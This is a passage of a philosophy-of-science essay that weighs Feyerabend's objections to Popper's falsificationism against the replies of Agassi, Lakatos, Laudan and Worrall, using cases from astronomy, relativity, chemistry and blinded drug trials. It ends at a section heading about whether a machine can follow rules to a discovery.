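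Feyerabend claimed that his argument would hold even if his history were "a fairy-tale", because the tale would still show how a desire to be rational could block progress. An invented case can show that this is possible, but his argument from history requires an actual advance that depended on breaking a rule. Similarly, *Relativism, a Case Study* reports that many philosophers of science can accept that the change to Copernicus's theory was messy, but not that scientists choose theories by leaps of faith and justify them afterwards through propaganda.

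The history supports a narrower conclusion than Feyerabend's. Galileo needed to contradict accepted physics and to keep working on a theory while strong objections to it remained unanswered. A rule requiring scientists to drop any theory in that position would have stopped him, so it is too simple. But he had arguments and observations for much of what he claimed, and nothing in the record shows that the new astronomy would have failed if he had presented his ideas about motion as new.

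## The case against Popper's falsification rule

Philosophers disagree about whether Popper proposed the kind of rule that would have stopped Galileo. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend listed what he took to be the Popperian school's rules for the natural sciences, including "A theory that contradicts an accepted basic statement must be given up" and "Ad hoc hypotheses are forbidden". A basic statement reports a particular observable event, as in "There is a black swan on this pond".

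Popper's own rules are milder, since they require a reproducible effect before a theory counts as falsified and allow added assumptions that make the theory easier to test. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) conceded that a theory's admirers can always rescue it with an ad hoc assumption. He said that doing so means "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status", and lowering a theory's status is much less severe than forbidding it.

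Some readers thought Popper liberal enough to accommodate Galileo. Feyerabend replied that critical rationalism either supplies definite rules, which would have damaged science, or fits every situation and is only "a collection of slogans". But a rule can have conditions and still forbid something, as a speed limit that exempts ambulances does. Feyerabend's objections may therefore defeat the strict rule, which Lakatos called naive falsificationism, but not the one Popper stated.

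### Every theory has counterexamples

Feyerabend's simplest objection is that no theory agrees with all the known facts in its field, so scientists who dropped every theory with a counterexample would have none left. He compared this strict rule to a medicine that cures only patients who are free of bacteria. He also argued that many of these conflicts come from the most precise measurements, so careless work cannot explain them all.

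Some of the conflicts are numerical. In 1906 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann reported measurements of how electric and magnetic fields deflect fast electrons that contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity, then a year old. Its supporters kept the theory anyway. Other conflicts are visible to anyone. Newton thought that light consists of extremely thin rays. A mirror's surface is rough compared with such rays, so they should bounce off in all directions and the mirror should look like a wall. Newton's teacher Isaac Barrow noticed that Kepler's theory of lenses gives the wrong position for objects near the focus, but said that no such difficulty would make him give up what was "manifestly agreeable to reason". Feyerabend thought Barrow was unusual only in mentioning the problem.

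Popper's demand for a reproducible effect answers some of these examples. Later experiments supported Einstein, so neither Kaufmann's result nor Miller's was a good reason to abandon relativity.

Mercury is a harder case for Popper. The planet's closest point to the sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The movement of the reference system that astronomers use accounts for 5,026 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531, but Newton's theory doesn't explain the remaining 43. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859, and others confirmed it, so it was a reproducible effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein explained the 43 arcseconds with general relativity in 1915. Popper's rule seems to imply that they should have treated the most successful theory in physics as falsified for 56 years,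 with nothing to put in its place.

Joseph Agassi, a student of Popper's who urged his friend Feyerabend to become a faithful Popperian, has an answer to this. In *Popper and His Popular Critics* (2022), he calls it a "stupid idea" to keep one's faith in a refuted theory until a replacement turns up. On this view, astronomers should have stopped believing that Newton's theory was exactly true but could still have used it to predict eclipses, just as an engineer uses a formula she knows is only approximate.

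This position is consistent, but it makes falsification less important. If scientists may go on using and developing a falsified theory, they know not to believe it but must still decide what to work on, which was Feyerabend's main concern.

He also pointed out that refutation cannot decide between two theories that both face contrary evidence. Astronomers had evidence against both Copernicus and Ptolemy. The idea of a moving earth survived only because its supporters treated it "with kindness", and they could have treated the older system the same way. Popper's best reply is that scientists should compare such theories by how much they rule out and how well they have survived severe tests. That is reasonable, but the comparison then decides between the theories, which is what falsification was supposed to do.

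### Which assumption is at fault?

Nobody can predict Mercury's position from Newton's law of gravity alone. An astronomer also needs the masses of the planets, the assumption that there are no others nearby, and a theory of how the air bends light. telescoper.blog's *Irrationalism and Deductivism in Science* (2024) summarises the French physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that theory and experiment never meet "face-to-face", because every comparison involves many such auxiliary assumptions. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and the American logician W. V. Quine. It changes the argument on which Popper built his account of testing. If T is the theory, O the predicted observation, and A₁, A₂ and so on the auxiliary assumptions, the argument becomes:

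- If T and A₁ and A₂ and the rest are all true, then O. O does not occur. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂ and the rest is false.

The argument is still valid, but it no longer shows which assumption is false. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. In 1846 the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury and proposed a planet closer to the sun, which he called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist. This time the false assumption was Newton's law of gravity, but Le Verrier could not have told the two cases apart by logic alone.

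Popper knew that logic alone cannot show which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails, which is one reason he thought science needed rules of method. His rules give some guidance in such cases. They allowed Le Verrier to propose both Neptune and Vulcan because astronomers could look for them, but Popper would have objected if Le Verrier had declared Vulcan invisible after nobody found it. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper also demanded that scientists agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. He complained that psychoanalysts had never said what response from a patient would count against psychoanalysis, rather than just against a particular diagnosis.

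Still, Popper's rules would not have settled what astronomers should do next about Mercury. Some astronomers suggested that a cloud of dust near the sun was pulling on the planet, which was also testable. Scientists could work through a long series of such proposals, each acceptable by Popper's standard, without questioning Newton's theory.

Agassi offers the mathematician Henri Poincaré as an example of a scientist who chose not to protect a theory. In 1902 Poincaré wrote that if experiments ever refuted Newton's mechanics, he would save it by reinterpreting it. Agassi says Poincaré bravely gave up this plan and sided with Einstein at a conference in 1911. The story is doubtful, because Einstein complained after the conference that Poincaré had simply been against relativity. But Agassi is right that scientists can decline to rescue a theory even when a rescue is logically possible.

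Popper's stated view already allowed for the Duhem–Quine problem, so the problem does not refute it, but it does weaken the contrast between refutation and confirmation that made his view attractive. One black swan refutes "All swans are white" if everyone accepts that it is a swan and that it is black. In physics, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of many assumptions is false, and scientists need judgement to decide which one to change.

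### Room for ad hoc hypotheses

Newton dealt with the problem of mirrors by proposing that a ray is reflected by "some power of the body" spread evenly over its surface, and not by any single point. He had no independent evidence for such a power. Feyerabend thought such stopgaps were useful because they show which facts a new theory might explain, and so suggest what to work on. The wave theory of light filled this gap by explaining that a polished mirror gives a clear image because the bumps on its surface are much smaller than the wavelength of the light.

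Physicists often cannot tell in advance whether an untestable addition will become testable. In 1957 Feyerabend helped organise a conference in Bristol where critics accused David Bohm and his colleague Jean-Pierre Vigier of bringing untestable metaphysics back into physics. Bohm and Vigier had tried to explain the randomness of quantum events by a hidden fluid at a deeper level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they replied that atoms had once been equally hidden, until Einstein's prediction about Brownian motion gave physicists a way to test for them. Feyerabend defended their right to pursue the idea.

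A Popperian can reply that Popper's rules apply to testing theories, not inventing them, so a physicist may use any trick she likes while still working out an idea. The philosopher Herbert Feigl made this distinction in criticising Feyerabend. Feyerabend agreed that the two activities can differ in principle, but said that scientists mix them in practice. They go on interpreting evidence to suit their ideas, and setting difficulties aside, long after they have proposed a theory. He thought forcing them to separate the two would have ruined science.

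Popper had a better reply in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He wrote that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, that a myth may contain important anticipations of later science, and that being untestable does not make a theory unimportant or meaningless. But supporters of an untestable theory cannot claim that scientific evidence supports it. By this standard, Bohm and Vigier were free to work on their fluid as long as they admitted that they had no evidence for it yet.

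This reply answers most of the objection. The objection still holds against the rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientists should reject additions that make a theory harder to test. It is much weaker against the 1962 version, in which such additions only lower a theory's standing, though a young theory with low standing can still lose its funding.

The dispute also affects Popper's criticism of Marxism. He thought Marx's early predictions were testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until nothing could refute the theory. The British philosopher Roy Edgley goes too far when he writes, in *Anarchy in Academia*, that Feyerabend's ideas "decisively undermined falsificationism", and with it Popper's critique of Marxism. If new theories deserve time to develop, a Marxist can ask for time too, but people can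 still ask what Marxists have done with it. Supporters of atomic theory eventually produced a precise prediction that could have failed. Popper's complaint was that the Marxists' changes had made such predictions impossible.

### What a successor leaves unexplained

Popper also thought that scientists should replace a well-tested theory only with one that is more testable and contains the old theory, or at least a good approximation to it. The new theory should account for the old one's successes, correct its mistakes and make further predictions.

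Feyerabend objected that revolutions rarely happen this way. A theory that overthrows an established view at first explains only a few striking facts. As its supporters extend it, they pursue the questions it raises and lose interest in the old ones. Physicists no longer ask what the earth rests on, how dense phlogiston is or how fast the earth moves through absolute space. Later scientists compare the new theory with the parts of the old one they remember, and conclude that the new theory explains everything the old one did and more. Feyerabend called this an "epistemological illusion".

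A new theory can drop a question without losing knowledge if it shows that the question depends on a false assumption. Asking what the earth rests on, for example, assumes that the earth needs support. But sometimes a new theory does lose an explanation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals are so alike, since they thought all metals contained it. The oxygen theory could not explain this, and chemists had no good explanation until the twentieth century, when they understood how metals share electrons. Earlier chemists were still right to adopt the oxygen theory, even though a rule that a successor must explain everything its predecessor explained would have forbidden it.

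Popper's rule works better for Newton and Einstein. Agassi points out that Newton's formula for kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is the first term in an expansion of Einstein's:

kinetic energy = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

Here m is a body's rest mass, v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, the earth's orbital speed, the second term is less than a hundred-millionth of the first. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, Einstein's value is 39 per cent higher than Newton's. Relativity therefore explains why Newton's formula works so well for planets and fails for fast particles.

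Feyerabend doubted that physicists had derived the successes of Newton's theory from Einstein's. To explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, they used Newton's theory to calculate the 531 arcseconds caused by the other planets. They then added 43 arcseconds from a solution of Einstein's equations for an imaginary universe containing only one central body. Feyerabend called this an "ad hoc approximation", because nobody had solved Einstein's equations for a system of many bodies and shown that they gave Newton's result.

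Feyerabend was right that physicists had no exact solution, but he overstated the problem. In 1938 Einstein, Leopold Infeld and Banesh Hoffmann derived approximate equations of motion for several bodies from general relativity, with Newton's law as the leading term. Astronomers now use such equations to calculate planetary positions. Popper asked only for a good approximation, so the objection fails for the change from Newton to Einstein, though it holds for the change from phlogiston to oxygen, when chemists gave up a working explanation and had no replacement for a long time.

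### Mass in Newton and in Einstein

The energy formulas agree, but the m in Einstein's formula stands for mass at rest, and Feyerabend denied that this is what Newton meant by mass. He had raised this objection in 1962, while he was still a critical rationalist.

Popper's account works when two theories make contradictory predictions in the same terms. Under Kepler's laws, each planet moves in a perfect ellipse, but under Newton's theory, the planets pull each other slightly off their ellipses. Both theories predict the same planet's position, so an observation that agrees with Newton can contradict Kepler. Feyerabend accepted that Newton's theory had falsified Kepler's laws in this way, but he denied that Einstein's theory had done the same to Newton's.

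In Newton's physics, the mass of a body is the same for everyone who measures it, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, no quantity has both properties. Physicists can use either of two quantities instead, rest mass and relativistic mass, which are related as follows:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram and each moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. In Newton's physics the combined lump has a mass of 2 kilograms. In relativity each moving lump has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25 kilograms. If no energy escapes, the combined lump, now standing still, has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. The extra half kilogram comes from the energy of the lumps' motion, which has turned into heat.

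Rest mass is the same for every observer, but it is not additive, since two lumps with rest masses of 1 kilogram each combined into one of 2.5 kilograms. Relativistic mass is additive, but it depends on the observer. Someone travelling alongside one of the original lumps would measure its relativistic mass as 1 kilogram instead of 1.25. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend attributed the difference to the assumption in Newton's physics that only physical interactions can change a body's mass. In relativity, an observer can change a body's relativistic mass by speeding up, without touching the body.

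"The mass of this lump is 1 kilogram" therefore expresses one claim in Newton's theory and another in Einstein's. If one physicist says that mass never depends on speed and another says that it does, they may not be contradicting each other, just as "Ann is at the bank" and "Ann is not at the bank" can both be true if one speaker means a river bank. Feyerabend called theories incommensurable when their main terms differ in this way, so that neither theory follows from the other and their predictions cannot logically contradict each other. *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* describes another of his examples, the medieval idea of impetus, an inner force that keeps a thrown stone moving. He argued that nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms, because in Newton's physics a moving body needs no force to keep it going.

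According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Feyerabend concluded that a theory incommensurable with its predecessor could neither explain the predecessor's successes nor falsify it in the way Popper required. He also argued that Popper, like the dogmatic philosophies he opposed, had protected the established theory's concepts from criticism by requiring terms to keep their meanings.

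### Can incommensurable theories be compared?

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" in stronger and weaker senses. Sankey (2006) defines incommensurability in *Incommensurability* as a relation of "incomparability, or limited comparability". Shapere (1998) attributes the stronger sense to Kuhn and Feyerabend in *Incommensurability*, writing that they considered rival theories' concepts of mass too different "to be compared at all". But Feyerabend denied only that logic could compare the theories' predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, in his view, experiments could still decide between the theories.

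Feigl had asked him how that was possible if each theory gives its own meaning to the result. Feyerabend answered that a new theory can win by correctly predicting something the old theory cannot explain, as the kinetic theory did with Brownian motion. Scientists then abandon the old theory because its picture of the world is incompatible with a better-supported theory, even though no prediction of one has formally contradicted a prediction of the other.

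In practice, physicists can usually compare the predictions more directly. Suppose they send electrons at 60 per cent of the speed of light into a magnetic field that bends their path into a half-circle before they hit a photographic plate. If Newton's formulas predict a spot 8 centimetres from the point of entry, Einstein's predict one at 10 centimetres, because they give the electrons 1.25 times the momentum. The physicists can measure the distance with a ruler and see which prediction is right without using the word "mass".

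The two theories agree about lengths here because the plate and the ruler are at rest in the same laboratory. This answers a possible objection from Feyerabend, that the word "centimetre" has changed its meaning too, since lengths in relativity depend on the observer. In Popper's favourite example, the shift in the stars during an eclipse, astronomers could likewise compare both theories' predictions with the same photographs. Popper noted in *Conjectures and Refutations* that Newton's physics predicts a shift about half as large as Einstein's, if light consists of particles that gravity attracts.

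To test a theory, Popper needed only a description of the result that both sides were willing to accept for that purpose. The description could itself depend on theory, since Popper, like Feyerabend, held that all observations are "interpretations in the light of theories". The objection from incommensurability therefore weakens Popper's view of testing only a little. It is a stronger objection to the idea that a successful theory logically contains the one it replaces, since Einstein's theory reproduces Newton's numbers but not his concept of mass.

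Feyerabend eventually came close to this conclusion himself. In an appendix to the third edition of *Against Method*, he wrote that incommensurability is "a problem for philosophers not for scientists". He thought it arises when philosophers give scientific terms precise, fixed meanings, and disappears when they use the terms as scientists do, flexibly and with some ambiguity.

Other critics argued that the idea of incommensurability makes no sense. *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1974 argument that if we could not translate any of what some people said, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking a language. He argued that if we can explain in English how their concepts differ from ours, the difference cannot be as deep as it seemed. In 1981 Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against Feyerabend and Kuhn. He thought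 it incoherent to say that Galileo's concepts were incommensurable with ours and then to describe them at length.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that people with incommensurable theories cannot understand each other, but Feyerabend thought they could. He held that people can learn a new set of concepts as a child learns a first language, without translating it into one they already have. He thought they could then use both sets on different occasions, though not in the same argument. A physics student does this when she learns Newton's concept of mass one year and Einstein's the next. She can explain in ordinary English how the two concepts differ, but she would be wrong to combine a premise about mass from one theory with a premise about mass from the other to reach a conclusion. The claim that the two sets of concepts cannot be combined in one argument is coherent, but it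 is much less alarming than the claim that scientists have no rational way to choose between the theories.

Another reply relies on Saul Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference. On this theory, a word such as "water" refers to a particular substance because speakers have had causal contact with it, not because they describe it correctly. People who thought water was an element and people who think it is a compound can therefore disagree about the same liquid. The theory works well for "Mercury" and "electron" but less well for "mass". Newton's contemporaries dealt with slow bodies, whose rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal, so nothing in their experience determined which of the two they were referring to. Still, physicists who agree about which planet or particle they are observing have enough in common to test both Newton's theory and relativity.

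### Critical rationalism as a way of life

After 1967 Feyerabend no longer tried to correct Popper's philosophy from within. In *Against Method* he asked whether science as we know it could exist under the rules of critical rationalism, and whether living by those rules is desirable. He answered the first question with a "firm and resounding NO", but considered the second far more important.

Feyerabend complained that Popper's school had drawn its ideas from an attempt to understand Einstein's revolution in physics and then extended them to politics and private life. He thought this was the worst possible way to deal with human interests and freedom. He feared that people who treat everything with scientific detachment might become "miserable, unfriendly, self-righteous mechanisms without charm and humour". He quoted the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who had wondered whether being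 an objective observer of nature would weaken him as a human being.

Feyerabend offered no evidence for this fear and wrote only that he suspected it was justified. It also applies more to Popper's demand that people try as hard as possible to overthrow their own ideas than to his demand that they hold their beliefs open to criticism. The first demand is much better suited to research than to friendship, since a man who constantly tries to refute his belief that his friend is honest will probably lose the friend. The second is compatible with an ordinary friendship, because he can trust his friend and still be willing to listen if someone shows him that money is missing.

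Agassi criticizes Feyerabend's later views, writing that "anything goes" abandons "all sense of discrimination" and that Feyerabend wanted people to encourage folly when they needed only to tolerate it. But he calls the objections of Popper's popular critics a "somewhat reasonable protest" against the very high standards Popper set. He thinks a liberal society can include people who are not critically minded, though a critical attitude can hardly exist without liberalism. On this view nobody has to live as a critical rationalist, which removes much of what Feyerabend feared.

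Feyerabend and the critical rationalists would still have had grounds to disagree about education. Feyerabend wanted children to learn the standards of science as they learn a game, "without serious commitment", and to decide as adults whether to take them seriously. A critical rationalist could accept this for the standards of physics or chemistry, but less easily for criticism itself, because a pupil who has not learned to question what she hears is poorly prepared to make that choice.

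## Whether weaker rules of method survive

The best reply to Feyerabend is that scientists do better with rules of method than without them, even if every useful rule has exceptions. Wearing a seat belt is likewise good advice, although a belt occasionally traps a driver in a burning car.

The defender then has to explain what such a rule requires of a scientist, who can always claim that her case is an exception. Imre Lakatos, the friend to whom Feyerabend addressed *Against Method*, proposed evaluating research without telling scientists what to do. The American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed tying each rule to an aim and checking whether following the rule had served that aim in the past.

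### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos agreed with Feyerabend that every theory faces contrary evidence from the start, and that scientists are often right to carry on regardless. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) argued that philosophers had gone wrong by judging one theory at a time. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. The hard core of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, supporters change the belt and keep the core, as Le Verrier did when he proposed Neptune. A programme also has a "heuristic", a set of problem-solving techniques that suggests which changes to try.

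Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes keep leading to new predictions, some of which observation confirms. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain facts after they are known, especially facts that a rival programme predicted. By this standard, Le Verrier succeeded in predicting Neptune but failed with Vulcan.

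Scoring a programme takes judgement. Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it beforehand, so general relativity earned no credit for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which astronomers had known for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count if the programme's founders did not design its hard core to explain it. Lakatos also called a programme degenerating if its successful predictions came from a series of patches rather than from its heuristic. He compared the people who apply such standards to a jury that needs common sense as well as a judge's directions, and he wanted their verdicts to be open to appeal.

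Lakatos did not tell scientists to leave a degenerating programme. He wrote that a programme that is badly behind "may still stage a comeback", and that people can be wise only in hindsight.

### "Anarchism in disguise"

Feyerabend thought this concession left the standard with nothing to do. He first made the argument in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), and its steps are as follows:

1. Either Lakatos's standard sets a time after which scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, or it does not.
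2. If it does, it will sometimes end a programme that would have recovered.
3. If it does not, a scientist can stay with any programme for ever without violating the standard.
4. The standard is therefore either harmful or empty.

Lakatos had given new theories time to develop because early failures can mislead. Feyerabend argued that the same reasoning counts against any deadline: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He called Lakatos's standard a "verbal ornament" if it had no deadline. He repeated the charge in the chapter on Lakatos in the 1975 edition of *Against Method*, which *Feyerabend 16* (2018) quotes at length. There he called Lakatos's philosophy "an anarchism in disguise" and remarked that the butterfly emerges when the caterpillar has reached its lowest stage of degeneration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's standard to a police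 force that can describe people as criminal or law-abiding but can never arrest anyone.

Some research programmes do recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit, and more careful measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. Lakatos reconstructed Prout's programme as an attempt to replace the mistaken theories chemists relied on to measure atomic weights. A century later physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture in which about three quarters of the atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest a weight close to 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Chemists had been purifying their samples by methods that could not separate the two kinds.

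A more awkward case involves Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, who argued in 1974, with Lakatos's active help, that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people in many countries scored far higher on IQ tests than their parents or grandparents had, and heredity could not explain such large gains over one or two generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia's description of the environmental programme as "spectacularly vindicated" is a little strong, because a cause of differences between generations need not also cause differences between groups living at the same time. But within thirteen years, a programme that Lakatos had helped to mark as failing had produced the most striking new fact in the field.

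Both cases show that a poor score can mislead, but they are weaker evidence that a deadline would have prevented the discoveries. Physicists found the two kinds of chlorine through work on radioactivity and on beams of charged atoms, which did not depend on anyone still defending Prout's hypothesis. Flynn worked largely with scores that armies and schools had already collected, so he could have managed without a large grant for environmental research. To prove that a deadline does harm, Feyerabend needed a case in which a theory recovered through the work of people the deadline would have stopped. Copernicus's theory is a better candidate, since Galileo's work on motion grew out of his attempt to defend it.

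### Public scores, journals and grants

In a note to a 1971 paper, Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a research programme with advising scientists what to do. Lakatos thought a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but may not deny its poor record. He wrote that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" and irrational only to deceive oneself about the risk. He wanted people to record the scores of rival programmes and display them in public.

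This weakens the third step of Feyerabend's argument. A standard can be useful without forbidding anything. If a hospital publishes the death rates of each surgeon's patients, people can still choose the surgeon with the worst record, but few will. A doctoral student deciding where to spend the next five years can use a research programme's record in the same way.

The comparison works only if past results are some guide to future ones. Lakatos acknowledged this in the same paper, writing that his method needed an additional principle of induction to connect success in the game of science with progress towards the truth, which was a large concession for a follower of Popper. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini wrote an imaginary dialogue between Lakatos and Feyerabend, based on their papers and letters. In it, Lakatos uses the principle to advise a scientific community to put most of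 its resources, though not all, into the programme that has been progressing. He calls this a "whiff" of inductivism, and Feyerabend replies that it is more like a storm.

The advice to favour progressing programmes depends on how often each kind of programme succeeds and how much its successes are worth. Suppose that over ten years 40 of every 100 progressing programmes produce an important result, and only 5 of every 100 degenerating ones do. A foundation can expect 40 important results if it gives 100 grants to progressing programmes, and 22 or 23 if it divides the grants equally between the two kinds. If the results are equally valuable, it should favour progressing programmes, even though it will miss a few recoveries. But if a result from a revived programme is worth more than eight ordinary ones, because it overturns a whole field, the advice is wrong. Neither Lakatos nor Feyerabend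 had such figures, but Feyerabend's examples suggest that the rare successes may be the valuable ones.

Lakatos went further than publishing scores. He wrote that supporters of a degenerating programme could mostly continue only in private. He said research foundations should refuse them money and editors should refuse their papers, which would usually contain "solemn reassertions" of the old position or verbal adjustments to explain away contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he declined to advise scientists or funders, which does not fit this passage.

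In Motterlini's dialogue, Feyerabend replies that Lakatos's standards permit any choice, yet Lakatos relies on editors and funders to make some choices nearly impossible. By the standards alone, the scientist who persists has done nothing irrational, so Lakatos has no argument for punishing her. Feyerabend also mocks the demand for honesty, comparing it to a law that lets a thief steal as much as he likes provided he admits it.

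The joke about the thief fails, because a group that has to announce that it has made no successful new prediction for twenty years will lose students and support. The complaint about editors and funders is more serious, but it applies more to funders. Editors judge finished work. Flynn's paper reported new facts, so an editor who followed Lakatos's advice would have had no reason to reject it, whatever the programme's record. A funder has to judge work that nobody has done yet, and usually has little to go on except the record. For an experimenter who needs a laboratory, being refused money amounts to a deadline, so Feyerabend's objection to deadlines applies in full. Funders can still reply that money is limited, and that turning down one proposal to support a better one does not imply that anybody is irrational. That defence works if there are many funders with different tastes, but not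 if they all rely on the same score.

Lakatos's surviving letters contain threats to demolish Feyerabend but no developed answer to the dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which calls the matter an open problem. The 1971 note contains at least half an answer. It shows how people can use a score as a guide without being bound by it, but leaves unclear how much weight they should give it.

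### Laudan's rules as means to aims

Laudan's first contribution was to distinguish accepting a theory from working on it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he held that scientists may reasonably accept the approach that has solved the most problems while working on one that is currently solving them faster. Scientists could therefore have good reason to work on a new theory such as Galileo's physics long before they had good reason to accept it. But the distinction gives them no reason to work on Feyerabend's caterpillar, a degenerating programme, because such a programme by definition solves problems slowly.

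Laudan gave a more general answer in his 1987 paper "Progress or Rationality?". He argued that rules of method look like plain commands only because the people who state them leave out the aim. Popper's "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is short for something like "If you want theories that take risks, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". The full version is a claim about means and ends, and it may be false. Laudan thought that people could test rules like other claims about what leads to what, by looking at the record. If one way of working has regularly served an aim and its rivals have not, scientists should presume that it will continue to do so.

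On this account, a single exception is much weaker evidence against a rule. A man who smokes all his life and dies at ninety-five does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives, because the claim is about what usually happens. Similarly, one successful ad hoc hypothesis does not show that avoiding such hypotheses is a bad policy. To show that, Feyerabend would also have had to count the failures, which he never did.

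Laudan also complained that critics who use history in Feyerabend's way ignore differences in aims. If Galileo wanted something other than what a modern physicist wants, we can learn little from his breach of a modern rule about whether the rule serves the modern aim. This is a good objection to anyone who only lists famous scientists and the rules they broke. It is less effective against Feyerabend, who claimed that the breaches produced results that defenders of the rules value.

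### Blinding in drug trials

The rule that drug trials should be blinded has a clear aim and a long record. In a blinded trial, the patients do not know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, an imitation with no active ingredient, and in many trials the doctors who assess them do not know either. In Laudan's form the rule is "If you want to find out how much of the patients' improvement the drug itself causes, conceal who is receiving it". Patients who expect to get better often report that they have, and doctors who expect a treatment to work tend to see improvement.

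In 1994, John Noseworthy and colleagues reported a direct test from a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was receiving. The neurologists who knew found that one of the treatments was helping, while those who did not know found no benefit.

Researchers sometimes waive the rule for good reasons. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis of the lungs. The researchers decided against full blinding because it would have meant giving the comparison group four useless injections a day for months. Instead they had specialists read the chest X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug. They could also compare deaths, since a doctor's hopes can hardly affect a judgement about whether a patient is alive,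 as they can one about whether a patient walks more easily. Within six months 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest.

Other exceptions arise because researchers have more than one aim. If a patient in a blinded trial collapses, the doctor may need to know at once what the patient has taken, and the patient's safety matters more than an unbiased result. In some trials, such as those comparing surgery with exercise, researchers cannot conceal the treatment from the patients, but they can still conceal it from the person who measures the outcome.

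These exceptions do not make the rule useless, because its purpose explains them. A researcher who wants to drop blinding has to say why expectations cannot affect her result or what matters more than blinding, and her colleagues can check the answer before the trial begins. They can see, for example, whether she is counting deaths or asking patients how they feel. A physicist who asks for an exemption because his theory is young and promising gives his colleagues much less to check. Feyerabend was right that nobody can list every exception in advance, but people who know what a rule is for can often recognise a new exception.

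The evidence on blinding is still hard to interpret. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by about a third on average. In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 reviews of medical treatments, and found no average difference in estimated effects. The comparison within single trials is stronger evidence, since trials that differ in blinding usually differ in other ways too, and Moustgaard's team did not recommend giving up blinding. But their result could have counted against the rule, and more results like it should lead researchers to narrow the rule.

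### Whether research decides the rules

Laudan's defence gives up much of what Feyerabend attacked. Doctors adopted the rule of blinding after learning about the effects of expectation, and could not have worked it out from the idea of rationality. Laudan used this example in *Science and Values* (1984) to show how discoveries change methods. Feyerabend did not dispute this. He wrote in *Against Method* that people can evaluate and improve their standards, though the principles they use to do so can also change.

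The British philosopher John Worrall thought Laudan had conceded too much. In "The Value of a Fixed Methodology" (1988), he argued that the rule to test a theory against its plausible rivals had stayed the same throughout. Once doctors learned that expectation can make patients feel better, expectation became a rival explanation of every cure, and the old rule required them to exclude it. Without a fixed rule of this kind, Worrall argued, nobody could say that the new methods were better than the old ones and not just different.

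Worrall's rule may be the best candidate for a rule that is both useful and free of exceptions. It is useful because a researcher who follows it has to ask what else could have produced her result. But its usefulness depends mostly on which rival explanations count as "plausible", and only knowledge of the subject can settle that. Galileo's opponents thought they had excluded the plausible rival explanations of the falling stone. They lacked a physics in which a released stone keeps the tower's motion, and following the rule would not have given them one.

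Feyerabend and Laudan still disagree about how far to trust past success. Feyerabend warned that procedures that worked before "may create havoc when imposed on the future". This can happen, but he gave no reason to think it usually does, and his own comparison of reason to a map implies that a traveller without special knowledge should follow the map. Laudan's presumption is reasonable wherever the same kind of problem keeps coming up and researchers can find out who was right.

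Drug trials meet both conditions, because researchers have run many thousands of them and can compare the results. There are far fewer cases for testing rules for choosing between fundamental theories. When Laudan and his colleagues tested general claims about scientific change in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), they had only a modest collection of historical case studies, and historians seldom agree about what a single case shows. Feyerabend took most of his examples from changes in fundamental theory, where scientists have few earlier cases from which to learn which rule usually works.

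## Whether a machine can follow rules to a discovery

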